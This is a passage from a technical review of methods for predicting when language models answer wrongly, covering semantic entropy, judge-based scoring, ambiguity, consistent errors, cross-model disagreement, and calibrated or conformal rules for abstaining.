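Some published figures are misleading even when the answers have been graded accurately. Phillips and colleagues report F1 as well as AUROC. F1 is high when most flagged answers are wrong and most wrong answers are flagged, and it depends on the cut-off for flagging. Half the answers in their ScienceQA set are wrong, so flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.667. On this set, Semantic Volume had an F1 of 0.666 for Qwen3-8B but an AUROC of 0.481, slightly worse than chance.

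Bad marking can't explain away the finding that spread predicts errors. The maths and multiple-choice questions of Arana and colleagues, and the clinical questions of Testoni and Calixto, have a number or a letter as the answer, so wording and length don't affect whether an answer is right. Disagreement still predicted errors on these questions. With five samples, the AUROCs of 0.68 on the maths questions and 0.66 on the multiple-choice questions are realistic estimates of how well it does so.

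The ranking of the spread scores is much less certain. Geometric Volume beats semantic entropy by 0.02 on average, which is small compared with the differences between datasets, and a change in how answers are marked could plausibly reverse the order.

It remains unclear whether sampling predicts wrong answers better than the probability of a single answer does. Hobelsberger and colleagues didn't adjust their probabilities for length, so any marking that penalised long answers would have made those probabilities look better. This bias is least likely on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, and there the probability of one answer reached 0.838, compared with 0.736 from five stated confidences. That result covers only one small model and one set of problems, but it is reason enough for anyone whose service provides token probabilities and gives short answers to check how well those probabilities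 predict errors before paying for ten samples.

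## When does agreement or disagreement among samples mislead?

A rule that abstains when samples disagree rests on two assumptions: that varied answers are probably wrong and that matching answers are probably right. Either can fail. The table gives an example of each of the four possible cases, with ten samples per question:

| | Acceptable answers among the samples | No acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
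| Scattered samples | Ten different bridges, for "Name a bridge over the Thames" | Ten wrong dates, for an obscure person's birthday |
| Unanimous samples | "Paris" ten times, for the capital of France | 1931 ten times, for a bridge that opened in 1937 |

Spread leads the system to the right decision on the birthday and Paris questions, but not on the bridge and year questions. The ten samples that each name a different Thames bridge have a discrete semantic entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples, so the system abstains even though any of the ten would have been a good answer. The ten samples that all give the same wrong year, 1931, have an entropy of 0, so the system gives that year as its answer.

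Scattered samples can also mix right and wrong answers. If ten answers about the year the bridge opened split 6–3–1, and only the answer given once, 1937, is correct, a random sample is wrong 90% of the time and abstaining is sensible. High spread misleads only when most of the varied answers are acceptable.

### Varied answers that are all acceptable

Ilia and Aziz (2024) argue in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* that semantic entropy is a good guide only when right answers differ in wording and not in meaning. Their example is the question "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. They imagine several models answering it, including one that gives a different sensible answer every time. Another also varies its answer every time, but some of its answers are nonsense. A third mostly repeats the same piece of nonsense. Semantic entropy gives the first two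 models the maximum score and makes the third look the most reliable.

They propose judging each response by itself instead of comparing it with the others. A judge a(x, s) returns 1 if response s is an adequate reply to question x under any plausible reading, and 0 if it isn't. The average verdict estimates the probability that the model gives to adequate responses, which they call PROBAR:

PROBAR(x) = (1/M) Σ a(x, sᵢ), summed over the M responses

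With a perfect judge, PROBAR estimates single-draw accuracy, p, directly, so spread isn't needed as a substitute. PROBAR is 1 for the ten Thames bridges and 0 for the ten identical wrong years, so a good enough judge handles both misleading cases.

Ilia and Aziz tested this on four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per prompt. Some prompts came from Abg-COQA, a set of conversations about passages. In one passage, a girl's mother finds a red book and then a green one, and the question is "What colour was it?" They also used 1,070 ambiguous general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA and a task in which the model had to supply the next word of a text. Because the OPT models are good at predicting words, they created failures by swapping half of the texts for unrelated ones.

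PROBAR predicted errors better than entropy, semantic entropy and a version of P(True) in nearly every test, including on unambiguous questions. The researchers attribute its advantage on those questions to the judge catching answers that the model gave confidently but wrongly. One exception was OPT-13B on AmbigQA, where PROBAR had no advantage. The AmbigQA samples differed mostly in wording, so the models seldom produced the multiple meanings that PROBAR is designed to handle.

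Better clustering would not have closed the gap. The researchers manually grouped the responses for 50 of the Abg-COQA conversations by meaning, and semantic entropy based on these clusters still did worse than PROBAR with an automatic judge.

That judge, the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-Nemo, agreed with the researchers' own marks on only about 76% of responses. Their figures for OPT-30B imply that the judge accepted 80% of adequate responses and 28% of inadequate ones, so PROBAR would average 0.80 on a question where every response is adequate and 0.28 where none is. That gap is enough to tell the two kinds of question apart if the judge's mistakes vary from one response to the next. But when all ten responses are the same, the judge in effect makes one decision ten times, so a unanimous wrong answer would get a PROBAR of 1 about 28% of the time.

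Two features of the tests probably make PROBAR look better than it is. First, the judges were newer and more capable than the OPT models they judged, and on AmbigQA the judge had only its own knowledge to rely on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from consulting a better model, which the developer of a leading model can't do. Second, the researchers divided each question's semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of meanings in its sample. This gives a 5–5 split a score of 1, the same as ten different answers, although ten different answers are surely a worse sign when a question has one right answer.

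### Ambiguous questions and missing context

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests how much the usual scores weaken when a question has several valid answers or is unclear. It compares three versions of each of 539 questions. The first version has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail, such as a name, so that nobody could tell what it meant. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked or rewrote every one. For the unclear questions, a response counted as right only if it asked for clarification.

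The table shows how well various scores predicted errors, averaged over five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| U_EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
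| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores in the comparison did worse in both of the harder settings. They were too high when a question had several valid answers, because a model that can name several desert animals, for example, spreads its probability over them. They were too low when a question lacked details, such as which battle it was about, because a model tends to pick one battle and answer about that.

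This helps explain why *MAQA* (2024), the dataset these questions came from, found that AUROC fell much more on questions with several right answers than on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. Most ambiguous questions sound as though they have one answer, and models answer them as if they do.

Ambiguity still makes semantic entropy somewhat less useful for predicting errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that error rates rose steeply with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but much less on ambiguous ones. For Qwen3-14B, an error predictor that used only semantic entropy had a rejection ratio of 0.641 on TriviaQA and 0.421 on AmbigQA. They also cite Tomov and colleagues (2025), who reported that such scores were close to random on ambiguous questions. Tomov and colleagues proved that consistency-based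 scores are guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only if the question allows only one answer.

Leaving out a passage can have the same effect as leaving out a name. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 400 SQuAD questions with progressively shorter versions of their passages, and drew ten short answers each time. Entropy rose as the passage shrank, as it should, but the share of the most common answer fell more slowly. On 148 questions that depended on the passage, accuracy without it was 5%, though the most common answer still made up 52% of the samples.

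van Buuren concludes that entropy responds better to missing information than the top answer's share does. The 148 questions are weak evidence for this, because he selected them partly for having high entropy without the passage and almost none with it. Over all 400 questions, the advantage was small. Entropy explained at most 5.7 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy.

His counts of unanimous answers are more informative. On 95 questions, the model was always right with the full passage and gave essentially one answer without it. That answer was right for 54 of the questions and wrong for the other 41 (43%). One of the 41 asks what "AFC" stands for. The passage is about the Super Bowl, so the expected answer is "American Football Conference", but without the passage the model answered "Asian Football Confederation". That is a good answer to the question as written, but a user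 who meant American football would get the wrong answer, with no disagreement among the samples to indicate the error.

### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

Researchers call uncertainty *aleatoric* if it comes from the question and *epistemic* if it comes from the model's ignorance. A system should respond to them differently. It can give any one answer when several are valid, ask the user to clarify when the question is unclear, and look up the answer or decline when the model doesn't know it. A single score for how much the samples vary doesn't distinguish these cases.

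Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test for ignorance in 2024, called iterative prompting. The system asks a question, adds the model's answer to the prompt and asks again. The idea is that a model that knows several valid answers will carry on giving them in the same proportions, whereas one that is guessing will be swayed by the answer already in the prompt. The score is the mutual information between the two answers, y₁ and y₂:

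I = Σ p(y₁, y₂) log [p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) p(y₂))]

For example, suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often when first asked, so the entropy of its first answer is 0.69. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB each have probability 0.25, and the mutual information I is 0. If the model always repeats the answer in the prompt, AA and BB each have probability 0.5, and I is 0.69. The two cases differ in mutual information but not in the entropy of the first answer.

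This measure can still mislead. A model that knows both factions in the English Civil War might name the Royalists and then, seeing that answer in its prompt, name the Parliamentarians, or the reverse. The pairs would be AB and BA, and I would again be 0.69, as if the model were guessing. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, I is 0.

The score has performed poorly in practice. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured a rejection ratio of 0.014 for it on AmbigQA with Qwen3-14B, barely better than rejecting at random, and 0.204 on TriviaQA. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) note in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that the researchers who proposed the score reported gains mainly on questions with several valid answers and little benefit on ordinary questions.

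In 2024, Hou and colleagues instead wrote several clarified versions of a question and sampled answers to each. If the answers vary between versions but not within them, the uncertainty comes from the question's ambiguity. For example, when a model splits evenly between 2017 and 2018 for the Eagles' Super Bowl win, the overall entropy is 0.69. If it always answers 2017 when asked for the season and 2018 when asked for the date of the game, the entropy within each version is 0, so all of the uncertainty came from the question. The method is limited by the quality of the clarifications, which a person or model has to write.

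Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead train a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions. They also train two error predictors, E_a on ambiguous questions and E_u on unambiguous ones, and combine them according to the classifier's estimate â of the probability that the question is ambiguous:

predicted error = (1 − â) · E_u + â · E_a

Ambiguous questions are hard to recognise from the spread of a model's answers. On AmbigQA, the number of meanings among Llama 3.1 8B's samples and their entropy each identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54. The model's hidden states did better, at 0.71 to 0.73, so they contain some information about ambiguity that the samples don't reveal.

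With Qwen3-14B, the combined predictor raised the rejection ratio for semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. The gain on AmbigQA shrank to 0.016 when six uncertainty scores were used together.

These gains may not come from knowing which questions are ambiguous. If they did, the true labels should have helped at least as much as the classifier's estimates, but for semantic entropy the labels gave only 0.471 on AmbigQA and 0.673 on TriviaQA. For iterative prompting on TriviaQA, the ratio rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the estimates and fell to 0.196 with the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But the difference is so large that the classifier, which takes uncertainty scores as inputs, is more likely passing on other information about whether the answer is right.

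One of their own examples supports the same conclusion. The question of how many levels there are in Pac-Man has two defensible answers, 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. Semantic entropy alone led to a predicted error of 73.8%, and a second design, which adjusts the predicted error for ambiguity, lowered it to 0.0%. But the classifier gave this question a 53% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 44% for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet. Such a small difference hardly justifies so large a drop in predicted error.

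### Wrong answers that never vary

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, there is no disagreement to signal the error. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens and whether a model's hidden states can reveal the error. The study tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three sets, drawing ten samples per question. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a large group of questions had an entropy of exactly 0, including both questions it answered correctly and questions it got wrong.

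Their alternative signal is a *correctness probe*, a logistic regression that predicts from the hidden state whether the answer will be right. It resembles the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues, but is trained on answers marked right or wrong instead of on entropy. It reads the last token before the response begins, so it needs no samples. The probe's scores varied among the Qwen questions with zero entropy, and wrong answers often got scores that indicated a higher chance of error.

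The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, of the probe and of a combination of the two, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 / 0.813 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.642 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 / 0.888 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.709 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.671 / 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 / 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.746 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.755 / 0.789 |
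| Ministral 8B | 0.823 / 0.750 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.759 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.569 / 0.628 |

The probe beat semantic entropy in only three of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, two of them with Qwen. Phillips and colleagues recommend using both signals, and adding the probe usually improved the entropy scores they tried that take less compute than semantic entropy. The case for adding it to semantic entropy itself is weaker, because the combination always beat the probe but beat semantic entropy in only five of the 12 cases. This may be partly because they fitted the combination on the same questions as the probe. The probe would look more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the combination probably gave it too much weight. Each AUROC also comes from only 150 test questions, so small differences are weak evidence.

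AUROC can hide the most serious consequence of unanimous errors, which appears when a system must keep its error rate low. If the score is 0 for every unanimous set, the system has no way to answer some of those questions and not others. The strictest rule that answers anything answers all of them, and its error rate is

lowest achievable error = P(wrong | all samples agree)

If a model's samples agree on 400 of 1,000 questions and 60 of those 400 answers are wrong, no entropy cut-off can bring the error rate below 15% unless the system refuses every question. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, 9.5% of unanimous answers were wrong, so a system limited to a 5% error rate would have had to refuse every question. A probe can lower this minimum error rate because it ranks the unanimous answers.

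Phillips and colleagues show such a floor for Ministral 8B on BioASQ. Entropy scores alone couldn't reduce the error rate to 15% or below while still answering a useful number of questions, and adding the probe lowered the floor. Over targets from 5% to 30%, adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the average gap between the actual and target error rates only modestly, from 7.1 to 6.1 percentage points. For Llama on TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone reached the low-error range.

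Drawing more samples helps reveal errors only when the model's wrong answers vary more than its correct ones. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 99.9% of the time on questions it gets right and 95% of the time on some that it gets wrong. Ten samples will all agree on about 99% of the former and 60% of the latter. With 59 samples, the figures fall to 94% and 5%, so most of these errors now show some variation. But if the model also gives its wrong answers 99.9% of the time, agreement can't distinguish the two kinds of question at any sample size, because a larger sample only gives a better estimate of distributions that don't differ.

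### Consistent errors in larger models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 meant the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. On TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

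They then tested detection methods on four of the models, pairing right answers with one kind of error at a time. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the four models and two datasets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Correctness probe, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
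| Correctness probe, other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from the definition of self-consistent errors. Their entropy is about 0, so a right answer can tie with them or score higher, but not lower. If 90% of right answers are also unanimous, and ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.45. The drop in the other methods is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition. Even a probe with access to the hidden states is worse at telling these errors from right answers than it is with other errors, particularly on a kind of question it wasn't trained on.

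The AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones, its overall AUROC is 0.81 when a fifth of errors are self-consistent and 0.63 when three-fifths are. A model can therefore improve while the spread of its answers becomes a worse guide to its remaining mistakes, if more of those mistakes are self-consistent. This would explain why Lin and colleagues' scores helped least with the most accurate model. The models in these counts are old, though, so the counts don't show how consistent the errors of today's leading models are.

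### Does training make answers less varied?

A newly trained *base model* only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, often including training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

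Both methods can exaggerate a mild preference. They aim for a model that multiplies the base probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the starting model. In the standard model of preferences, if a share ρ of people prefer response A to response B, the difference in reward is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). For two responses that start out equally likely, the trained model's odds are then

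p(A)/p(B) = (ρ/(1 − ρ))^(1/β)

If 60% of people prefer A and β = 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. Sampling from the preference shares at a temperature of 0.1 would give the same result. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes the general argument and gives the example of two synonyms. People have almost no preference between them, yet the ideal trained model uses one nearly every time. If people slightly prefer the answer 1931 to 1932, the same arithmetic would remove most of the disagreement that a spread score depends on.

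Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often ten samples fall into a single cluster on TruthfulQA questions. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the assistant. The effect varied greatly between models. In a series built on Mistral-7B, the rate was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example responses and 4.0% after DPO. Tulu-3, which had DPO followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, reached only 0.5%. So preference training doesn't have to produce unanimous answers, and how often it does seems to depend a good deal on the training recipe.

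The rates depend on how one compares responses. In Liu's main test, 40% of response sets formed a single cluster when he grouped responses by shared word pairs, and 79% did when he grouped them by embeddings. Comparing words may also overstate how varied a base model's responses are, because the model has not been trained to give a tidy answer and stop.

Drawing more samples or raising the temperature did little to restore variety. The 40% figure is for ten samples at temperature 1. It was 46% with three samples and still 38% at a temperature of 1.5. On the single-cluster questions, which semantic entropy can't rank at all, the average entropy of the individual token choices had an AUROC of 0.603. This is weak, but it suggests that there was still slight uncertainty in the model's word choices even where its answers all had the same meaning.

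Studies suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied even on questions it gets wrong, so agreement among samples can mislead. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares two small Qwen2.5 models before and after such training, with 256 responses to each question. The entropy of their final answers fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never got right. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the number of distinct answers fell even further on unsolved questions than on questions in general. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the variety of meanings fell steadily during training. A model that has learned to settle on one answer for problems it can solve appears to do the same for problems it can't.

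### Asking other models

Samples from a different model may expose a consistent error that more samples from the same model can't. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, and Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

Hamidieh and colleagues build a score on this idea that needs only text. Their measure of a model's own spread is U_Deg, the average distance between two of its responses. They then compute the average distance between one of its responses and one from another model:

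U_total = 1 − average similarity between the model's responses and the other models' responses

They estimate epistemic uncertainty as the difference, U_total − U_Deg. Suppose a model always answers 1931, so U_Deg is 0. If four other models always answer 1929, 1931, 1932 and 1934 respectively, the average similarity is 0.25 and U_total is 0.75. If all four answer 1931, U_total is 0.

U_total can be smaller than U_Deg, which is supposed to be one part of it. For a model with the 6–3–1 split, U_Deg is 0.54. If the other models all answer 1931, U_total is 0.4 and the epistemic part is −0.14. A negative value makes sense if the other models' answers are treated as evidence for the leading answer, but it means that the two parts are not really amounts of uncertainty that add up to a total.

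The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included question answering, translation, summarisation and maths. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared two responses from each of the five models with ten from one. Averaged over the models, U_total had a higher AUROC than U_Deg on all ten tasks. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation from German. As the researchers had hoped, the extra term was most useful among the 5% of responses with the least spread, where the other models' responses disagreed clearly more with wrong answers than with right ones.

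Larger models benefited too. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still poor. The effect on accuracy was smaller than one would expect from the AUROCs. When the system rejected the most uncertain 20% of responses, switching to U_total raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA.

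Tan and colleagues use a second model without sampling from it. They give it the question and the first model's response, train a probe on its hidden states, and average the probe's score with the score from a probe on the first model. When the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. For responses from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, even a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it from 0.825 to 0.845, and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. The method takes one pass through the second model, but it requires marked answers for training and access to both models' hidden states.

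Disagreement between models can also mislead when a question has several valid answers. Five models asked to name a Thames bridge may each name a different one, and U_total would be high although all five were right. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the epistemic term predicted errors best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, and worst on summarisation, where one article can have many good summaries. Comparison with weaker models can also make a right answer look doubtful if only the strongest model gives it.

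Shared errors are the harder problem. If all five models learned the same wrong opening date from the same web page, they would all answer 1931, and U_total would be 0. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data may make their score too low, and they chose models from different developers to reduce the risk. The 9.6% overlap is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair in which the second model was five times the size of the first and would have known many of the answers. Two equally capable models might share more of their errors. The overlap among Iyengar's judges also suggests that models share more mistakes when judging than when answering, so it may be safer to ask a second model the original question than to ask it whether the first model's answer is right.

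## How is a score turned into a decision to answer or abstain?

A two-step rule combines set-level uncertainty with response-level confidence. The system draws M responses and computes their uncertainty, U(x). If U(x) is above a cut-off, τ, the system abstains. Otherwise, it returns the response with the highest confidence. The 6–3–1 bridge set has an entropy of 0.898, so the system would answer 1931 if the cut-off were 1 and abstain if it were 0.8.

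### A test on computer programs

In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. They drew 12 programs per problem, ran them on inputs that another model wrote, and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. If the semantic entropy was low enough, they returned the longest program in the largest cluster and checked it against the hidden tests.

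They also tried pooling six programs from each of two models, since a second model can expose a mistake that the first makes consistently. Pooling helped because the models seldom made the same mistake. On problems where at least three of six programs were wrong, five or more shared the same wrong behaviour 31% of the time when all six came from GLM4-9B and 49% of the time when all six came from Qwen3-8B. The rate was only 6% when three programs came from each model.

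The table shows the percentage of passing programs that the rule accepted when it also accepted 5% or 10% of the failing ones.

| Main model | One model, clustered by NLI | One model, clustered by output | Two models, clustered by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 / 10.0 | 39.6 / 62.0 | 72.5 / 78.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.6 / 9.2 | 18.0 / 36.0 | 48.9 / 77.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5.8 / 11.5 | 40.5 / 80.8 | 60.4 / 87.5 |

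The rule was no better than chance with NLI clusters, since it accepted passing and failing programs at about the same rate. Running the programs gave a useful score, and adding a second model improved it considerably.

Some of these figures probably don't correspond to any real cut-off. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B are the only models whose figure at 10% is almost exactly twice the figure at 5%. This would happen if many wrong sets were unanimous, so that even the strictest cut-off accepted more than 10% of failing programs, and the researchers read the figures at 5% and 10% off a straight line.

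The headline result, a relative gain in accuracy of about 53% (from 40.9% to 62.6% for Qwen3-Coder-30B), is also hard to interpret. The accuracy of accept-or-reject decisions has to lie between the share of passing programs accepted and the share of failing programs rejected. For gpt-oss-20B alone, those shares are 80.8% and 90%, but the reported accuracy is 46.7%, well below that range.

The share of returned programs that fail depends on the rule's acceptance rates and on how many of the selected programs would pass. Suppose the rule accepts 72.5% of passing programs and 5% of failing ones. If half of the selected programs would pass, 6% of those returned fail, but if only a tenth would pass, 38% fail.

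### Can one score do both jobs?

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) count how many other responses match each response, instead of computing a separate score for the whole set. They select the response with the most matches and abstain if its count is below a cut-off. Each response of 1931 in the bridge set has five matches, so the system answers if the cut-off is five and abstains if it is six. Like Lin and colleagues, they argue that a score for the whole distribution isn't directly suited to judging a particular response.

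Three sets of ten answers illustrate the difference:

| Split | Entropy | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 6–3–1 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 1.23 | 0.6 |

An entropy cut-off of 1 accepts a 5–5 tie and rejects a 6–1–1–1–1 split. This is the wrong way round for a system that returns the most common answer, because the top answer in the rejected set has more support and no close rival. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests, the best-supported response's own risk also predicted its quality better than the average distance over the set did.

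So the chosen response's confidence can often replace U(x), but only if it is comparable across questions. Average similarity is, but Geometric Suspicion isn't, because it ranks each response against the others in its set. Ten identical answers all get a suspicion of 0, and so would ten different answers that tied on all three of its measures. A system that chooses responses by a relative score like this still needs a separate measure of spread.

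A count of matches, like entropy, has the weakness of giving every unanimous set the same score. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also propose an *expected match count*, which can break some of these ties. They ask the model how many of the other responses match a given one, then average the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each. This requires token probabilities. Their comparison prompt includes the question, so "London" and "Paris" could count as a match when the question asks for any European capital.

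### From costs to a cut-off

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining scores 0. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

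so the system should answer only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so it takes almost six right answers to make up for one mistake.

Abstaining may also have a cost, such as an expert's time. If a right answer is worth b, a wrong one costs c and abstaining costs a, answering is better when

p > (c − a)/(b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 9, the system needs 90% confidence to answer if abstaining has no penalty, but only 80% if each abstention has a penalty of 1.

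### Turning a raw score into a probability

These rules need the probability that the answer is right, which is not the same as the share of samples that agree with it. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, the majority answer was right 90.5% of the time when all five samples agreed and 38.4% of the time when they didn't. The simplest calibration is to use these two figures as the probabilities for new questions of the same kind.

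At t = 0.85, a system with these probabilities would answer only when all five samples agreed. On the original questions, it would have given 381 right answers and 40 wrong ones, scoring 381 × 0.15 − 40 × 0.85 ≈ 23 points. Answering every question would have lost 23 points. At t = 0.95, the system would never answer.

For scores with many possible values, a common method is logistic calibration. It uses questions with marked answers to fit two numbers, a and b, in

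p̂ = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

where z is the raw score and p̂ is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Suppose z is entropy and the fit gives a = 2 and b = −2. A unanimous set then has a p̂ of 0.88 and the 6–3–1 bridge set 0.55. Since p̂ falls steadily as entropy rises, requiring p̂ > 0.85 is the same as requiring an entropy below 0.13. This turns the cost t into the cut-off τ of the two-step rule. With ten samples, the lowest discrete semantic entropy above 0 is 0.325, so here only unanimous sets would pass.

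Terven and colleagues tested calibration on Qwen3-14B, using P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, instead of agreement among samples. They fitted a and b on 500 TriviaQA questions, tested on 2,000 others, and averaged the results over t = 0.65 and t = 0.85. With raw P(True), the model answered 71% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Its average score was −0.075, which is worse than never answering. With calibrated P(True), it answered 20%, got 23% of those wrong, and scored +0.024 on average.

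This kind of calibration corrects the probabilities but leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so it can't fix a score that ranks answers poorly. At t = 0.85, the calibrated system answered only two of the 2,000 questions. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on 8,000 marked answers to judge whether an answer was right. This improved the ranking, and after calibration the system answered 31% of the questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong.

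### Putting a limit on wrong answers

A calibrated probability is estimated from a limited number of questions, so the system may still make more mistakes than its owner intended. *Conformal* methods use the marked questions to give a provable limit on mistakes. They assume that the marked and new questions are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. This holds if all the questions are drawn at random from the same source.

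Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Let L(λ) be that share among n marked questions when the system requires at least λ matches. They choose the lowest λ for which

(n · L(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. With 500 marked questions and a limit of 5%, the system may answer at most 24 of them wrongly. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the system also gets the new question wrong. That would make 25 errors among 501 questions, and since the new question is equally likely to be any of the 501, its chance of being one of the errors is at most 25/501, just under 5%.

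This guarantee holds on average over all possible sets of marked questions, so a particular set could still give a cut-off whose error rate exceeds the limit. A *high-probability* guarantee ensures that, for example, at least 95% of sets give a cut-off that meets the limit. This requires a stricter cut-off. With 500 marked questions and a limit of 10%, the on-average rule allows 49 errors. A high-probability rule allows 22 if it uses Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general bound, and 38 if it uses exact binomial probabilities.

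Both versions' guarantees apply to correctness as marked, which may differ from real correctness. For questions with long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers and adjusted its pass mark using 100 answers they had checked by hand. They calculate that, on average, the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one.

A limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions can also permit a high error rate among the answers that users see. If the system answers only 20% of questions and the limit is 5% of all questions, a quarter of its answers may be wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore bound the probability that an answer is right given that the system answers. They start from Bayes' rule:

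P(right | answers) = P(answers | right) · P(right)/P(answers)

Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions, and the system answers 70% of questions and keeps 90% of the right answers. Then 0.9 × 0.6/0.7, or 77%, of the answers it gives are right. Their bound replaces these probabilities with figures from the marked questions. It treats the model's accuracy on those questions as its exact accuracy on new ones, so the guarantee is doubtful when few questions are marked. Their score comes from the model's hidden states and needs no repeated sampling.

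Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use confidence intervals to limit the same error rate. For each possible cut-off on uncertainty, they count the marked questions that the system would answer and the errors among them. From these counts they compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate, and they choose the highest cut-off whose bound is at most the limit α. With probability at least 1 − δ, either no cut-off qualifies or the error rate among answered questions is at most α.

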